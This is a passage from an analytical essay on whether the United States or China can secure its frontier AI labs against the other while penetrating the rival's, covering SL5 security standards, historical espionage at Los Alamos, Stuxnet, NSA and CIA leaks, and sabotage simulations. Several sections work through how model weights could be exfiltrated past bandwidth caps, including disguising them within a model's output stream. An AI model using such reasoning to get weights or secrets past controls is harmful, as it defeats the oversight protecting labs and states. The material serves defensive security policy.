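A state can also obtain zero-days by law. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that supply network products in China to report newly discovered flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid researchers to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares companies' reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days.

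In the formula's terms, the rule gives China some of the flaws that a maker has found but not yet fixed. An American agency has no such law, so it has to find or buy the same flaws. The rule therefore distinguishes the two states better than their budgets do. It also gives some support to the defence claim, since the ministry can warn Chinese companies early.

The size of China's advantage from this rule is harder to judge. Once a software maker knows about a flaw, it usually starts fixing it, so the flaw's value to an attacker fades within weeks or months. The leading American AI companies don't offer their services in China, so their own code probably falls outside the rule, though the commercial software their staff use every day may be covered. Other governments could also pass similar laws. The European Union has adopted a narrower duty, which covers flaws that attackers are already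 exploiting. Companies that don't want to give the NSA a list of their weaknesses would resist an American version, which may preserve China's advantage for some time.

### The record of intrusions in both directions

If either country already had a large enough lead to both penetrate its rival and defend itself, it should have kept the other out of the places it cared about most. But the public record includes accusations of successful intrusions on both sides.

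In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the personnel and background-check records of more than 20 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. American officials blamed China, which denied it. In 2023 hackers whom the US government linked to China used the breach at Microsoft to read the cloud email of senior American officials. In 2024 the White House said that a Chinese campaign had reached at least nine American telecoms companies.

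In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools that, it alleges, a company in Nanjing ran mainly for Chinese intelligence and the army. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* lists the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy, NASA and the Senate among the agencies breached. However, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, citing Reuters, reports that the attempt on the Senate failed but that the hackers entered three unnamed Energy Department laboratories in 2024. The department's laboratories hold nuclear weapons research and some of the country's largest supercomputers, though neither report describes what the hackers reached there. In late 2026 American officials suspected China-linked hackers of entering FBI and Agriculture Department systems with the help of an AI tool. Gulf News' *US agency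 breaches raise alarm* notes that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and that China denied involvement.

Beijing makes similar charges. In 2022 Chinese authorities accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence of an NSA intrusion into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The foreign ministry says Washington has never responded on that case, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Outsiders have had little chance to check these accusations. But American intrusion into Chinese companies has independent support. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had got into the servers of the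 telecoms company Huawei, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

Some recent cases involve AI more directly. Feng quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who traces the hacking group NightEagle to the United States. The expert says the group has targeted leading Chinese companies in AI and large language models since 2023, and in one case stole emails for nearly a year. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google found that Chinese hackers pursue proprietary AI research and models, at AI labs and at other organisations that use AI. It also describes a campaign of deceptive emails to American AI policy specialists, which is closer to observation than to theft.

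No state has been named as responsible for the largest alleged theft near an AI site. In February 2026 an anonymous seller posted samples of what he said were more than 10 petabytes of data from the state supercomputing centre in Tianjin. SlashGear's *Alleged Supercomputer Hack Could Be The Biggest Breach In China's History* reports that several researchers judged the samples genuine and that the copying took over six months. Ten petabytes is thousands of times the size of a large model's weights. If the claim is true, someone asking for cryptocurrency on a messaging app did something that a foreign intelligence service would have considered a major success.

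American agencies also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes a warning about this from the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic says three Chinese labs sent its Claude models millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, so a lab could spend enough to reach SL5 and still lose some of its advantage to people who query its model.

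The public record is too incomplete to supply values for a and d, and most of the targets were far less protected than a lab at SL5 would be. None of these reports describes the theft of a leading lab's weights. Still, the United States' first-place ranking did not keep China out of American government systems, and, if Beijing is right, China's very large cyber workforce did not keep the NSA out of Chinese ones. President Trump, as quoted by Gulf News, said "We spy on China, they spy on us" and claimed that the Americans do it better. He may be right, but better spying would support only the claim about attack.

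### A weaker rival with one target

A state that spends less overall can still spend more on one target. Suppose A's defensive effort is ten times what B can put into attack, but A spreads it evenly over 50 important places, from power grids to ministries. If B puts everything into attacking one of them, A's defence there is only a fifth of B's attack. In the contest model with k = 1, B's chance of success is 83 per cent.

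A can concentrate its defence too, since it knows which labs matter most. To hold B to a 20 per cent chance of success at one lab, A would have to put 40 per cent of its defence there. If three labs have models of similar quality, B can choose any of them, and protecting all three to that standard would take 120 per cent of A's defence, so a tenfold advantage overall would not be enough. A would need to have only one lab worth stealing from, or accept that the others are exposed.

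The cost of a top hacking operation doesn't rule out poorer states either. RAND's strongest class of attacker spends up to $1 billion on an operation, and the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025. An exchange is a softer target than a lab at SL5 would be, but the case shows that a poor country can build a capable hacking force when it concentrates on one goal. Sabotage may be cheaper still. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a claim by the consultancy Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. The figure is second-hand and its basis isn't public, but if it is even roughly right, any rival state could afford to attempt sabotage.

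If B moves its people from defence to attack, as in the last row of the table, its own lab becomes easier to enter, and A's ways in rise from 45 to 81. So a weaker rival that concentrated everything on attacking one American lab would make it harder for the US to claim that its lab is safe, but easier to claim that it can break into the rival's. If the spending gap is moderate, the most likely result is that each state can get into the other's lab, with the richer state getting in more often.

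## Can a government facility keep out a rival that its owner could break into?

Even a rich state has trouble protecting 50 important places at once. It could instead gather its most important AI work in one closed site and guard it the way it guards nuclear weapons research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can do this, because only a government can vet staff intensely and threaten leakers with prison. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the essay behind the Institute for Progress's proposal, wants the government to own the buildings and run them in partnership with companies, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

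A site that could stop a superpower's top-priority operation would be stronger evidence that a state can defend its own AI labs than money alone is. But the rival can build one as well, and the claim that the state can penetrate rival labs would then have to hold for that site too.

### What the site would need

RAND's 2024 study lists measures for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a much more detailed draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes about 100 specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. RAND's study was about stolen weights, while the draft also aims to protect a lab against tampering and disruption.

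The draft starts with an air gap around the site's whole network. Inside it are smaller zones, called weight enclaves, for the machines that work directly on the model weights. Only tested, digitally signed code can run in these enclaves, and nobody may write and try out code inside them. Researchers experiment elsewhere on the closed network.

Each enclave also has a physical limit at its edge on how fast data can leave, so a thief who has beaten every other control still can't get a model's weights out in a useful time. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, assumes that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes a month to steal a leading model's weights. If the limit were 10 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), moving 2 terabytes would take more than six years. The limit doesn't protect algorithmic secrets. Dean treats the loss of 1 kilobyte of a month's best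 ideas as a serious breach, and at that rate 1 kilobyte would get out in a tenth of a second.

To protect secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to what their task requires. As a result, fewer devices hold a secret and fewer people know all of it.

The draft sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the lab rechecks those in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not go in alone. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a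 cut unnecessary or impractical.

The building has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled eavesdropper can use to reconstruct data. Ordinary data centres rarely have this shielding. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that current standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified sites.

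Everything that enters the site is a possible way in. RAND wants hardware and software to come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source, and the draft adds inspections for counterfeit and altered parts. Chips will take longer to secure, because the features that would protect a model even from someone who can touch the machine have to be designed in before production, and commercial designs don't yet cover physical attack. Training data can also carry hidden content meant to corrupt the model, and even an air-gapped lab would bring in large amounts of internet data on disks. Thiergart and colleagues require a quarantine for all outside data, but they concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

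RAND's SL5 has eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. Its experts disagreed about whether SL5 would be enough and whether it was needed. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation.

### The machines that serve the model

A lab trains a model once but runs it constantly, and the machines that run it need a copy of the weights. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that these machines need the same protection as the training site. RAND's SL5 measures, however, keep weights on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND wanted more research into how a lab could serve customers at SL5.

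The exit limit shows why this is hard. A token takes up about four bytes, so a service that produced a million tokens a second would send out about 4 megabytes a second. A thief who could use the whole stream by disguising the weights as ordinary answers would have 2 terabytes in about six days. Hiding them in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about a year and a half, or less with a bigger service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and do great harm to legitimate use.

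RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer by describing a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs finished models and uses one-way data links. Its designers believe construction could start today with proven technology. The tradeoffs are limited connectivity, software that doesn't change and very restricted access. The designers recommend the site for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

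A state could therefore protect a model that a few ministries use, but probably not the same model if millions of customers used it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this conflict between security and sales to ease, because they mainly consider a lab close to automating its own research, whose models would be worth more inside the lab than on sale. Until then, a lab that sells access to its best model keeps a copy of it outside the secure facility.

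### Cost, lead time and lost speed

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions on ordinary data centres, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Time is a bigger obstacle. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and Nevo thinks the United States is still years away. The SL5 Task Force hopes to have the groundwork ready by 2028 or 2029, after which a lab could switch to SL5 within six months. Dean forecasts that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months if a government made it a top priority.

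Dean also reports an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops, which he reads as showing some consensus that reaching SL5 would probably take top-priority help from a government and more than six months. People who go to such workshops may be more pessimistic than their colleagues, but the result fits the other estimates. A chip maker needs years to add a security feature, and a finished building may be unsuitable. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that dozens of American sites could end up as "stranded assets" because nobody can upgrade them to the necessary level.

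Nobody has measured how much research speed a lab would lose. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses a 10 per cent loss as an example and argues that it is better to keep 90 per cent of American progress than to let all of it leak. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, was more pessimistic in her talk *Security*. She said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. She also said that government clearances take too long, that many of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, and that top engineers don't want to move to the desert.

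The difference between these views matters a great deal in a race. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rival, the gap Dean assumes for 2025 and 2026. If security slows the lab by 10 per cent and the rival keeps its pace, the lead lasts five years. If security halves the lab's speed, the lead lasts one year. Aschenbrenner's comparison also assumes that protection works completely and that a lab without it loses everything. A site that only lowers the chance of theft provides less benefit for the same delay.

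### Where the labs stood in late 2026

In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most leading labs were just finishing SL2. The assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. If both are right, the labs rose about one level in a year and a half and still have two harder levels to reach.

The labs publish little about their own position. When Gladstone AI's founders criticised OpenAI in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the claims looked outdated and that the board's safety committee oversees a rigorous security programme. But *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a July 2025 roundtable with about 50 experts, describes many labs' security as closer to that of universities or start-ups than to the protection of nationally sensitive technology.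 The labs seem interested in SL5, since Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among their contributors, though they caution that being listed is not an endorsement.

Governments are mostly still writing standards. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy of July 2025, calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which NIST, the American standards agency, is developing. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of a threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), and held a two-day workshop. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, so work on the lower level was also unfinished.

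Government sites already run some commercial models. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing an air-gapped service based on GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced it would put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Training a leading model inside such a site is a much bigger step. Nevo's plan begins with small pilot sites that only run models, and leaves full-scale construction until the pilots have worked.

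### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

No AI lab has ever operated at SL5, so the best evidence comes from older secret facilities. The obvious comparison is Los Alamos, the model for most talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The US Army built the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico during the Second World War to design the atomic bomb. Guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. Historians know of no German spy who got in, and the American public learned of the laboratory only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

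The Soviet Union got in through the staff. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had been passing secrets to the Soviets since 1941 and arrived with the British team in 1944. The Americans had relied on Britain's clearance of him. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered his own description of it, and a machinist named David Greenglass supplied sketches. American codebreakers traced Fuchs through wartime Soviet cables in 1949, around the time the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb. The American government never charged Hall, whose role became widely known only in the 1990s. In 2019 two historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer.

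Los Alamos had partly given up compartmentalisation, the protection that SL5 depends on most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their work required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held weekly meetings where scientists with the right badge could discuss the whole bomb, because he thought this would speed up the work. AI labs that resist compartmentalisation now give the same reason.

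Dean uses the Manhattan Project to estimate how many AI employees might be spies. He starts from a rate of roughly 0.5 per cent among the thousand most important people, rising to 1 per cent as rival states take more interest. If each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that a group contains at least one spy depends on its size:

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy at 0.5% | Chance of at least one spy at 1% |
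|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 44 | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

At the lower rate, a lab could share a secret with about 44 people before reaching the contest model's threshold of 20 per cent. Aschenbrenner's "dozens" of people who need to know the details of a breakthrough would be near that limit, and a lab has many breakthroughs to protect. Better vetting should lower the rate, but a rival will also try harder to recruit from a smaller group, and the historical rate includes only identified spies. Dean thinks a team of 200 would probably include at least one spy or coerced employee, and that SL5 for algorithmic secrets would then be almost impossible. In his forecast, the United States reaches that level only in 2028, with about 100 people, relocated researchers and very capable AI systems to watch them.

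### Stuxnet at Natanz

Much of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was underground, and its control computers had no connection to the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached them. Researchers and journalists attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. People or equipment that moved in and out of the plant must have carried it to the computers, and in 2019 journalists reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped.

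A small Belarusian company identified the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Iran's Natanz plant. The security company Symantec later found traces of a version active by 2007, so the worm may have gone undetected in Iran for about three years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

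The air gap made the attack harder. The makers couldn't easily steer the worm from a distance, so they had to learn in advance how the plant worked and write that knowledge into the code. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching. Slayton estimated that the operation cost its makers more than it cost Iran, which seems to favour closed facilities. But she also estimated that each side valued its goal at about a hundred times what it spent. Tripling the cost of an attack won't deter a state that thinks the result is worth a hundred times the original cost, and a state may value a decisive lead in AI more than a delay to a nuclear programme.

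The air gap at Natanz didn't keep out the instructions used for sabotage, but it might have done better against the theft of a large file, which would have required bringing terabytes out.

### Leaks from the NSA and the CIA

US intelligence agencies have cleared staff, closed networks and compartments, but in the 2010s they lost very large amounts of secret material to people who worked for them.

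Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began collecting documents in 2012 and left for Hong Kong in May 2013. American officials estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents. The agency learned what he had taken when newspapers began to publish, less than a year after he started collecting. Its director then announced that system administrators would need a second person's approval for sensitive actions, which is one of the main measures in the SL5 draft.

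Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took material home for about 20 years, and no exit check stopped him. Prosecutors estimated that he took 50 terabytes, many times the size of the weights in Dean's calculation, and some of it was top secret. The FBI arrested him in 2016 while looking for the source of a different leak. He doesn't seem to have passed the material to anyone.

In 2016, a CIA software engineer named Joshua Schulte copied an archive of the agency's hacking tools. The agency learned of it about a year later, when WikiLeaks published the tools. An internal review found that employees had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency had few controls on removable storage and hadn't separated its most sensitive tools into compartments.

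Both agencies had far more experience of secrecy than any AI lab, but neither was applying anything like the SL5 measures on the systems concerned. The leaks are good evidence that government control alone does not make a site secure, but weaker evidence against the security of a site with exit limits, two-person control and enforced compartments.

### What the public record leaves out

Snowden and Schulte wanted to publish what they took, so their employers were bound to find out. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if a spy had copied Schulte's archive for a foreign service and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. The public cases therefore probably understate both how many breaches occur and how long they last.

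The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because governments rarely publish the attempts they stopped, and a recruiter whom a physicist turned away in 1944 left little trace. Without a record of the failures, nobody can work out how often serious attempts on secret sites succeed. A site with no known breach may be very secure, may have an undetected spy, or may never have faced a serious attack.

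The facility's own controls did not catch the intrusion in time in any of these cases. Codebreakers found the spy at Los Alamos by reading another country's messages. A foreign company discovered the intrusion at Natanz, and those at the NSA and the CIA came to light through journalists, WikiLeaks and an investigation into something else. A state could therefore wrongly believe for years that its AI site had kept everyone out.

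### A rival can build one too

If a government facility worked as its designers hope, it would multiply a lab's defence far more than any plausible difference in national budgets would. But Dean counts a lab as secure at SL5 if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. A lab that only just met this standard would have a 26 per cent chance of losing its weights at least once if it faced six independent attempts in a year.

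The facility does worse on the other three tests. It doesn't separate the two states, because China can pour concrete and vet physicists as well as the United States can. It is easy to copy, since RAND and the SL5 Task Force have published much of the design. And it supports only the defence claim. Suppose attack is the easier task, with k = 4 in the contest model, the two states make equal efforts, and a facility multiplies its owner's defence by 16:

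| Who has a facility | A gets into B's lab | B gets into A's lab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| Only A | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

Both claims hold only in the middle row. Once B has its own site, A's lab is as safe as before, but A can no longer get into B's. Any argument that a sealed American project could resist China's best operation is also a reason to think that a sealed Chinese project could resist America's.

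The situation in the middle row can last much longer when B is a smaller state. Iran built an isolated underground plant, and its enemies still got in. There is no public evidence that Iran has done the same to an American nuclear laboratory. Skill and resources probably explain this difference more than the facilities' defenses do.

### Would a head start help?

The remaining argument is that if A finishes its facility first, its own lab will be closed to B for a time while B's is still open to A. How long that lasts depends on how soon B starts. A project of this size would be visible from space, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so B would have years of warning while A was still building. If B began a year after A and built at the same speed, A's advantage would last a year.

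It is also unclear whether the United States would be first. Dean forecasts that both countries will reach SL5 for weights in late 2027, China a few months before the United States. In his scenario China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026, moves the work to a single development zone and accepts harsh restrictions because it fears American sabotage, while American data centres stay scattered. He could easily be wrong about the order, but a gap of a few months in either direction is short compared with the several years RAND allows for a top-priority operation.

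A new facility also can't recover methods that a rival has already copied, which is why Aschenbrenner wants strong protection for algorithmic secrets years before the weights become critical. Guards may not stop a spy who arrives as a member of staff. Fuchs was already working for the Soviets when he arrived at Los Alamos.

The same fact supports the strongest version of the head-start argument. An intelligence service that recruits people in B's AI companies now, or gets into the firms that will supply B's future site, may keep that access after B has sealed the building. A state that did this early and then closed its own lab could penetrate B's lab while defending its own for longer than the time between the two sites' completion. The plan depends on B not having done the same first, and B has had plenty of opportunity because two leading American labs are at or below SL3.

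## Is protecting one site easier than breaking into the rival's?

A state that moves its most valuable AI work into one building has only that building to guard, while its hackers can pick the weakest of the rival's labs. Guarding one site is easier than guarding ten, and getting into any one of ten sites is easier than getting into a particular one. The state therefore seems able to both defend its own work and penetrate a rival lab without any advantage in money or skill.

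Both steps are right, but they compare defending with attacking, and each state has to do both. In the contest model, suppose A and B put the same total effort into attack and into defence, with k = 1. A state with five labs spreads its defence evenly over them, and the rival aims its whole attack at one.

| Labs A must guard | Labs B must guard | A gets into a B lab | B gets into an A lab |
|---|---|---|---|
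| 5 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If A merges its five labs into one, B's chance of getting in falls from 83 to 50 per cent. But A is still far from safe, because B can concentrate its attack on that site just as A concentrates its defence there. Once B merges its own labs, A also loses its easy targets.

The two states differ only in the middle row, and the United States isn't the obvious candidate for A's position there. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a dozen or more American labs are developing leading models, each with its work somewhat spread out. In Dean's scenario, China brings its AI companies together first.

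The argument also tends to compare a state's best-protected site with the rival's weakest lab. A state may be able to defend its best site and break into one of the rival's labs, but the weakest lab may hold nothing worth taking.

### What has to leave the building

A better version of the argument starts from the difference between stealing a model and spoiling one. Suppose a leading model's weights fill 10 terabytes and a thief has 60 days to copy them out. The thief has to send 80 trillion bits in about 5.2 million seconds, or about 15 megabits per second, which is roughly the rate a household uses to stream one film in very high definition.

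The lab can try to detect this traffic or cap it, as in the SL5 draft. Detection is less reliable, because 15 megabits a second is only 0.015 per cent of a 100-gigabit connection's capacity. With a cap of 1 megabit a second, the 10 terabytes would take about two and a half years to copy out. A thief who accepts a less precise copy, a quarter of the size, needs only about 4 megabits a second instead of 15, so the lab has to base its cap on the smaller file.

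The cap doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit in a kilobyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab can keep its weights on servers and off every laptop, which removes whole categories of attack. But algorithmic secrets sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and they think isolating these completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Their strictest security level includes living quarters on the site. They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect, so a lab can't assume that its best ideas will be too large to steal easily.

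### Sabotage needs nothing to come out

Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop a saboteur, and many of the targets are outside the lab. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists chip factories, data centres, power stations, transmission lines and the models themselves as possible targets. He also lists people, from researchers to investors, whom an attacker might threaten or kill.

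Suppliers make a site especially hard to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from Gladstone AI, notes that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving the work to the United States would take years. Until then, an American project built from ordinary components would risk having Chinese backdoors inside its data centres, because guards would let the compromised parts in as normal deliveries.

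Sabotage isn't always easier than theft, as Slayton's example of Stuxnet shows. Cutting off a data centre's electricity may need little knowledge, but the owner notices at once and can start repairs. Corrupting a training run so that nobody notices is much harder. Unlike a thief, who has the stolen file, the saboteur may not learn whether the attack worked.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, describes a similar doubt in armed forces. A state that suspects hackers in its military systems can't tell whether a failure is the enemy's work or its own mistake. If both sides have this problem about equally, he thinks it could slightly favor peace, because complicated operations become riskier to start. Fearon doesn't discuss labs, but a lab with a disappointing model would face much the same uncertainty.

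So "they can't steal our weights" and "we can disrupt their training" can both be true. Suppose that in the contest model theft favours the defender (k = 1/4), sabotage favours the attacker (k = 4), and A and B make equal efforts. Each state then has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the other's weights and an 80 per cent chance of disrupting its training, so either could make both statements. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, examines the states' motives and reaches a matching result. His model of the American and Chinese race begins as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Both states end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

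### When the two states want different things

The difference between tasks could still give the two states different results if they had different aims. Mueller suggests that China might be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first, copying what it could, and counting on using the technology better than they did. Sabotaging American labs would then harm the source China was copying from. If the United States limited the theft of weights and China did not want to sabotage American labs, those labs would be fairly safe, and American hackers could still disrupt Chinese ones.

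This arrangement depends on Beijing's preferences, which could change much faster than a building can. Successful protection against theft might itself change them, because a follower that can no longer copy has less to lose from wrecking the leader's project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make a similar point about countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

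A state with no AI labs of its own can attack a richer rival's data centres and has none for the rival to attack in return. The rival would have to respond with some other threat, and Mueller notes that threats of punishment are hard to make credible when the attack is small or deniable.

### Can a state harden its data centres?

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, think that states can't, at least for now, protect AI projects against sabotage as well as they can protect a file. If they could, the difference between the tasks would disappear. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. (Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so even a buried one needs cooling equipment at the surface.) They also say that most labs have lax security, and that a powerful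 state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this soon would lose a lot of ground to its competitors.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the damage would last, because the owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. Later projects might spread their training over many sites or go underground. An attacker also risks retaliation. A 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative.

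Wildeford and Delaney also think China could very likely steal an American model today. They therefore see American labs' weights as vulnerable to theft and their training as hard to stop for long, which is almost the reverse of the scenario in question.

Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, objected to MAIM, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to stop the strike. Mazarr adds that neither government is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

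Part of this disagreement is about what sabotage has to achieve. Rehman and his colleagues count what an attacker would have to destroy to stop a whole country's AI effort. Hendrycks and Khoja aim for much less. They say the threat of sabotage is useful even against a rival that keeps racing, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. An attacker might spoil one training run by hitting a single target but would have to hit hundreds to stop a country, so both sides could be right about the numbers.

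Neither camp gives much support to the claim that one state could penetrate its rival's labs and still defend its own. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, both countries' projects are open to sabotage, and if their critics are right, both would survive it.

### A model of strikes on computing capacity

A 2026 simulation estimates how long the damage would last, but only for physical attacks on computing power. It begins with the amount of "effective" computing power that a developer needs to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective computing power is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a better training method has the same effect as adding chips. The simulation then projects each country's supply from Dean's forecast of world growth and data on existing clusters. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's computing power, which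 the simulation lowers to 9 per cent by the date of the strike because it assumes that smuggling and similar routes partly close.

More computing power also speeds up the search for better methods. The simulation accounts for this with a model of software progress from the group behind AI 2027. It then removes some of a country's computing power and measures how much later the country reaches the milestone. The runs differ in how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the defender's government gives the surviving chips to its leading lab.

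Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing computing power at once made surprisingly little difference because of growth. To take a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a country's computing power would double every year, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of either the data centres or the supply of new chips.

| Years after the strike | No strike | 90% of data centres destroyed | 90% of new chips cut off |
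|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 130 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 170 |

After three years, the country that lost its data centres is only about two months behind where it would have been, while the country that lost its chip supply is more than two years behind. In the simulation too, attacks on the supply chain caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centres did. No more than ten factories make or package the most advanced chips.

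An attack on chip factories works best early, before the chips it is meant to block are running. That is also when an attacker has the least evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous enough to justify a war. An attack on both factories and data centres stays useful for longer. The longest delays came when the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of existing capacity and then 90 per cent of new capacity each month.

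The defender can also recover by pooling its surviving chips. In the simulation, the government gave nine-tenths of them to the leading lab, which then used them only for research. This nearly cancelled the effect of the combined strike. If a lab had 20 per cent of the country's computing power before an attack destroyed half of the total, nine-tenths of the remainder would be 45 per cent of the original total, giving the lab more than twice what it had before the attack.

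The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years, though an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three. These figures depend on the defender continuing to race and to fund the effort, but strikes would probably scare off private investors, so actual delays might be longer. They also depend on AI research speeding itself up on a scale nobody has yet observed. The results cover the destruction of chips and factories and don't apply to hacking, corrupted data or attacks on staff.

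The two countries do differ in one way in the simulation. An American strike on Chinese computing power would be very difficult, and a Chinese strike on American computing power would be almost infeasible. China would have more targets to destroy and less ability to strike far from home, and attacking the factories in Taiwan would damage its own supply of chips. But this difference concerns missiles and distance, so an advantage there doesn't show that a country can keep spies out of its labs.

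### Seeing inside a rival's project

A saboteur needs to know which project matters and how close it is to success. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the chips and buildings may be a poor guide to progress. AI Frontiers gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. American intelligence agencies could detect computing power more easily than better methods.

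A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was about to pull ahead. Or it might miss a new design altogether. A state could also spread false information to look less advanced than it was. If progress came in a sudden burst, the evidence might arrive too late to use. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, AI systems take months or years, not days, to get from automated research to superintelligence. Months is still a short time for a state that first has to work out which of a dozen labs to watch.

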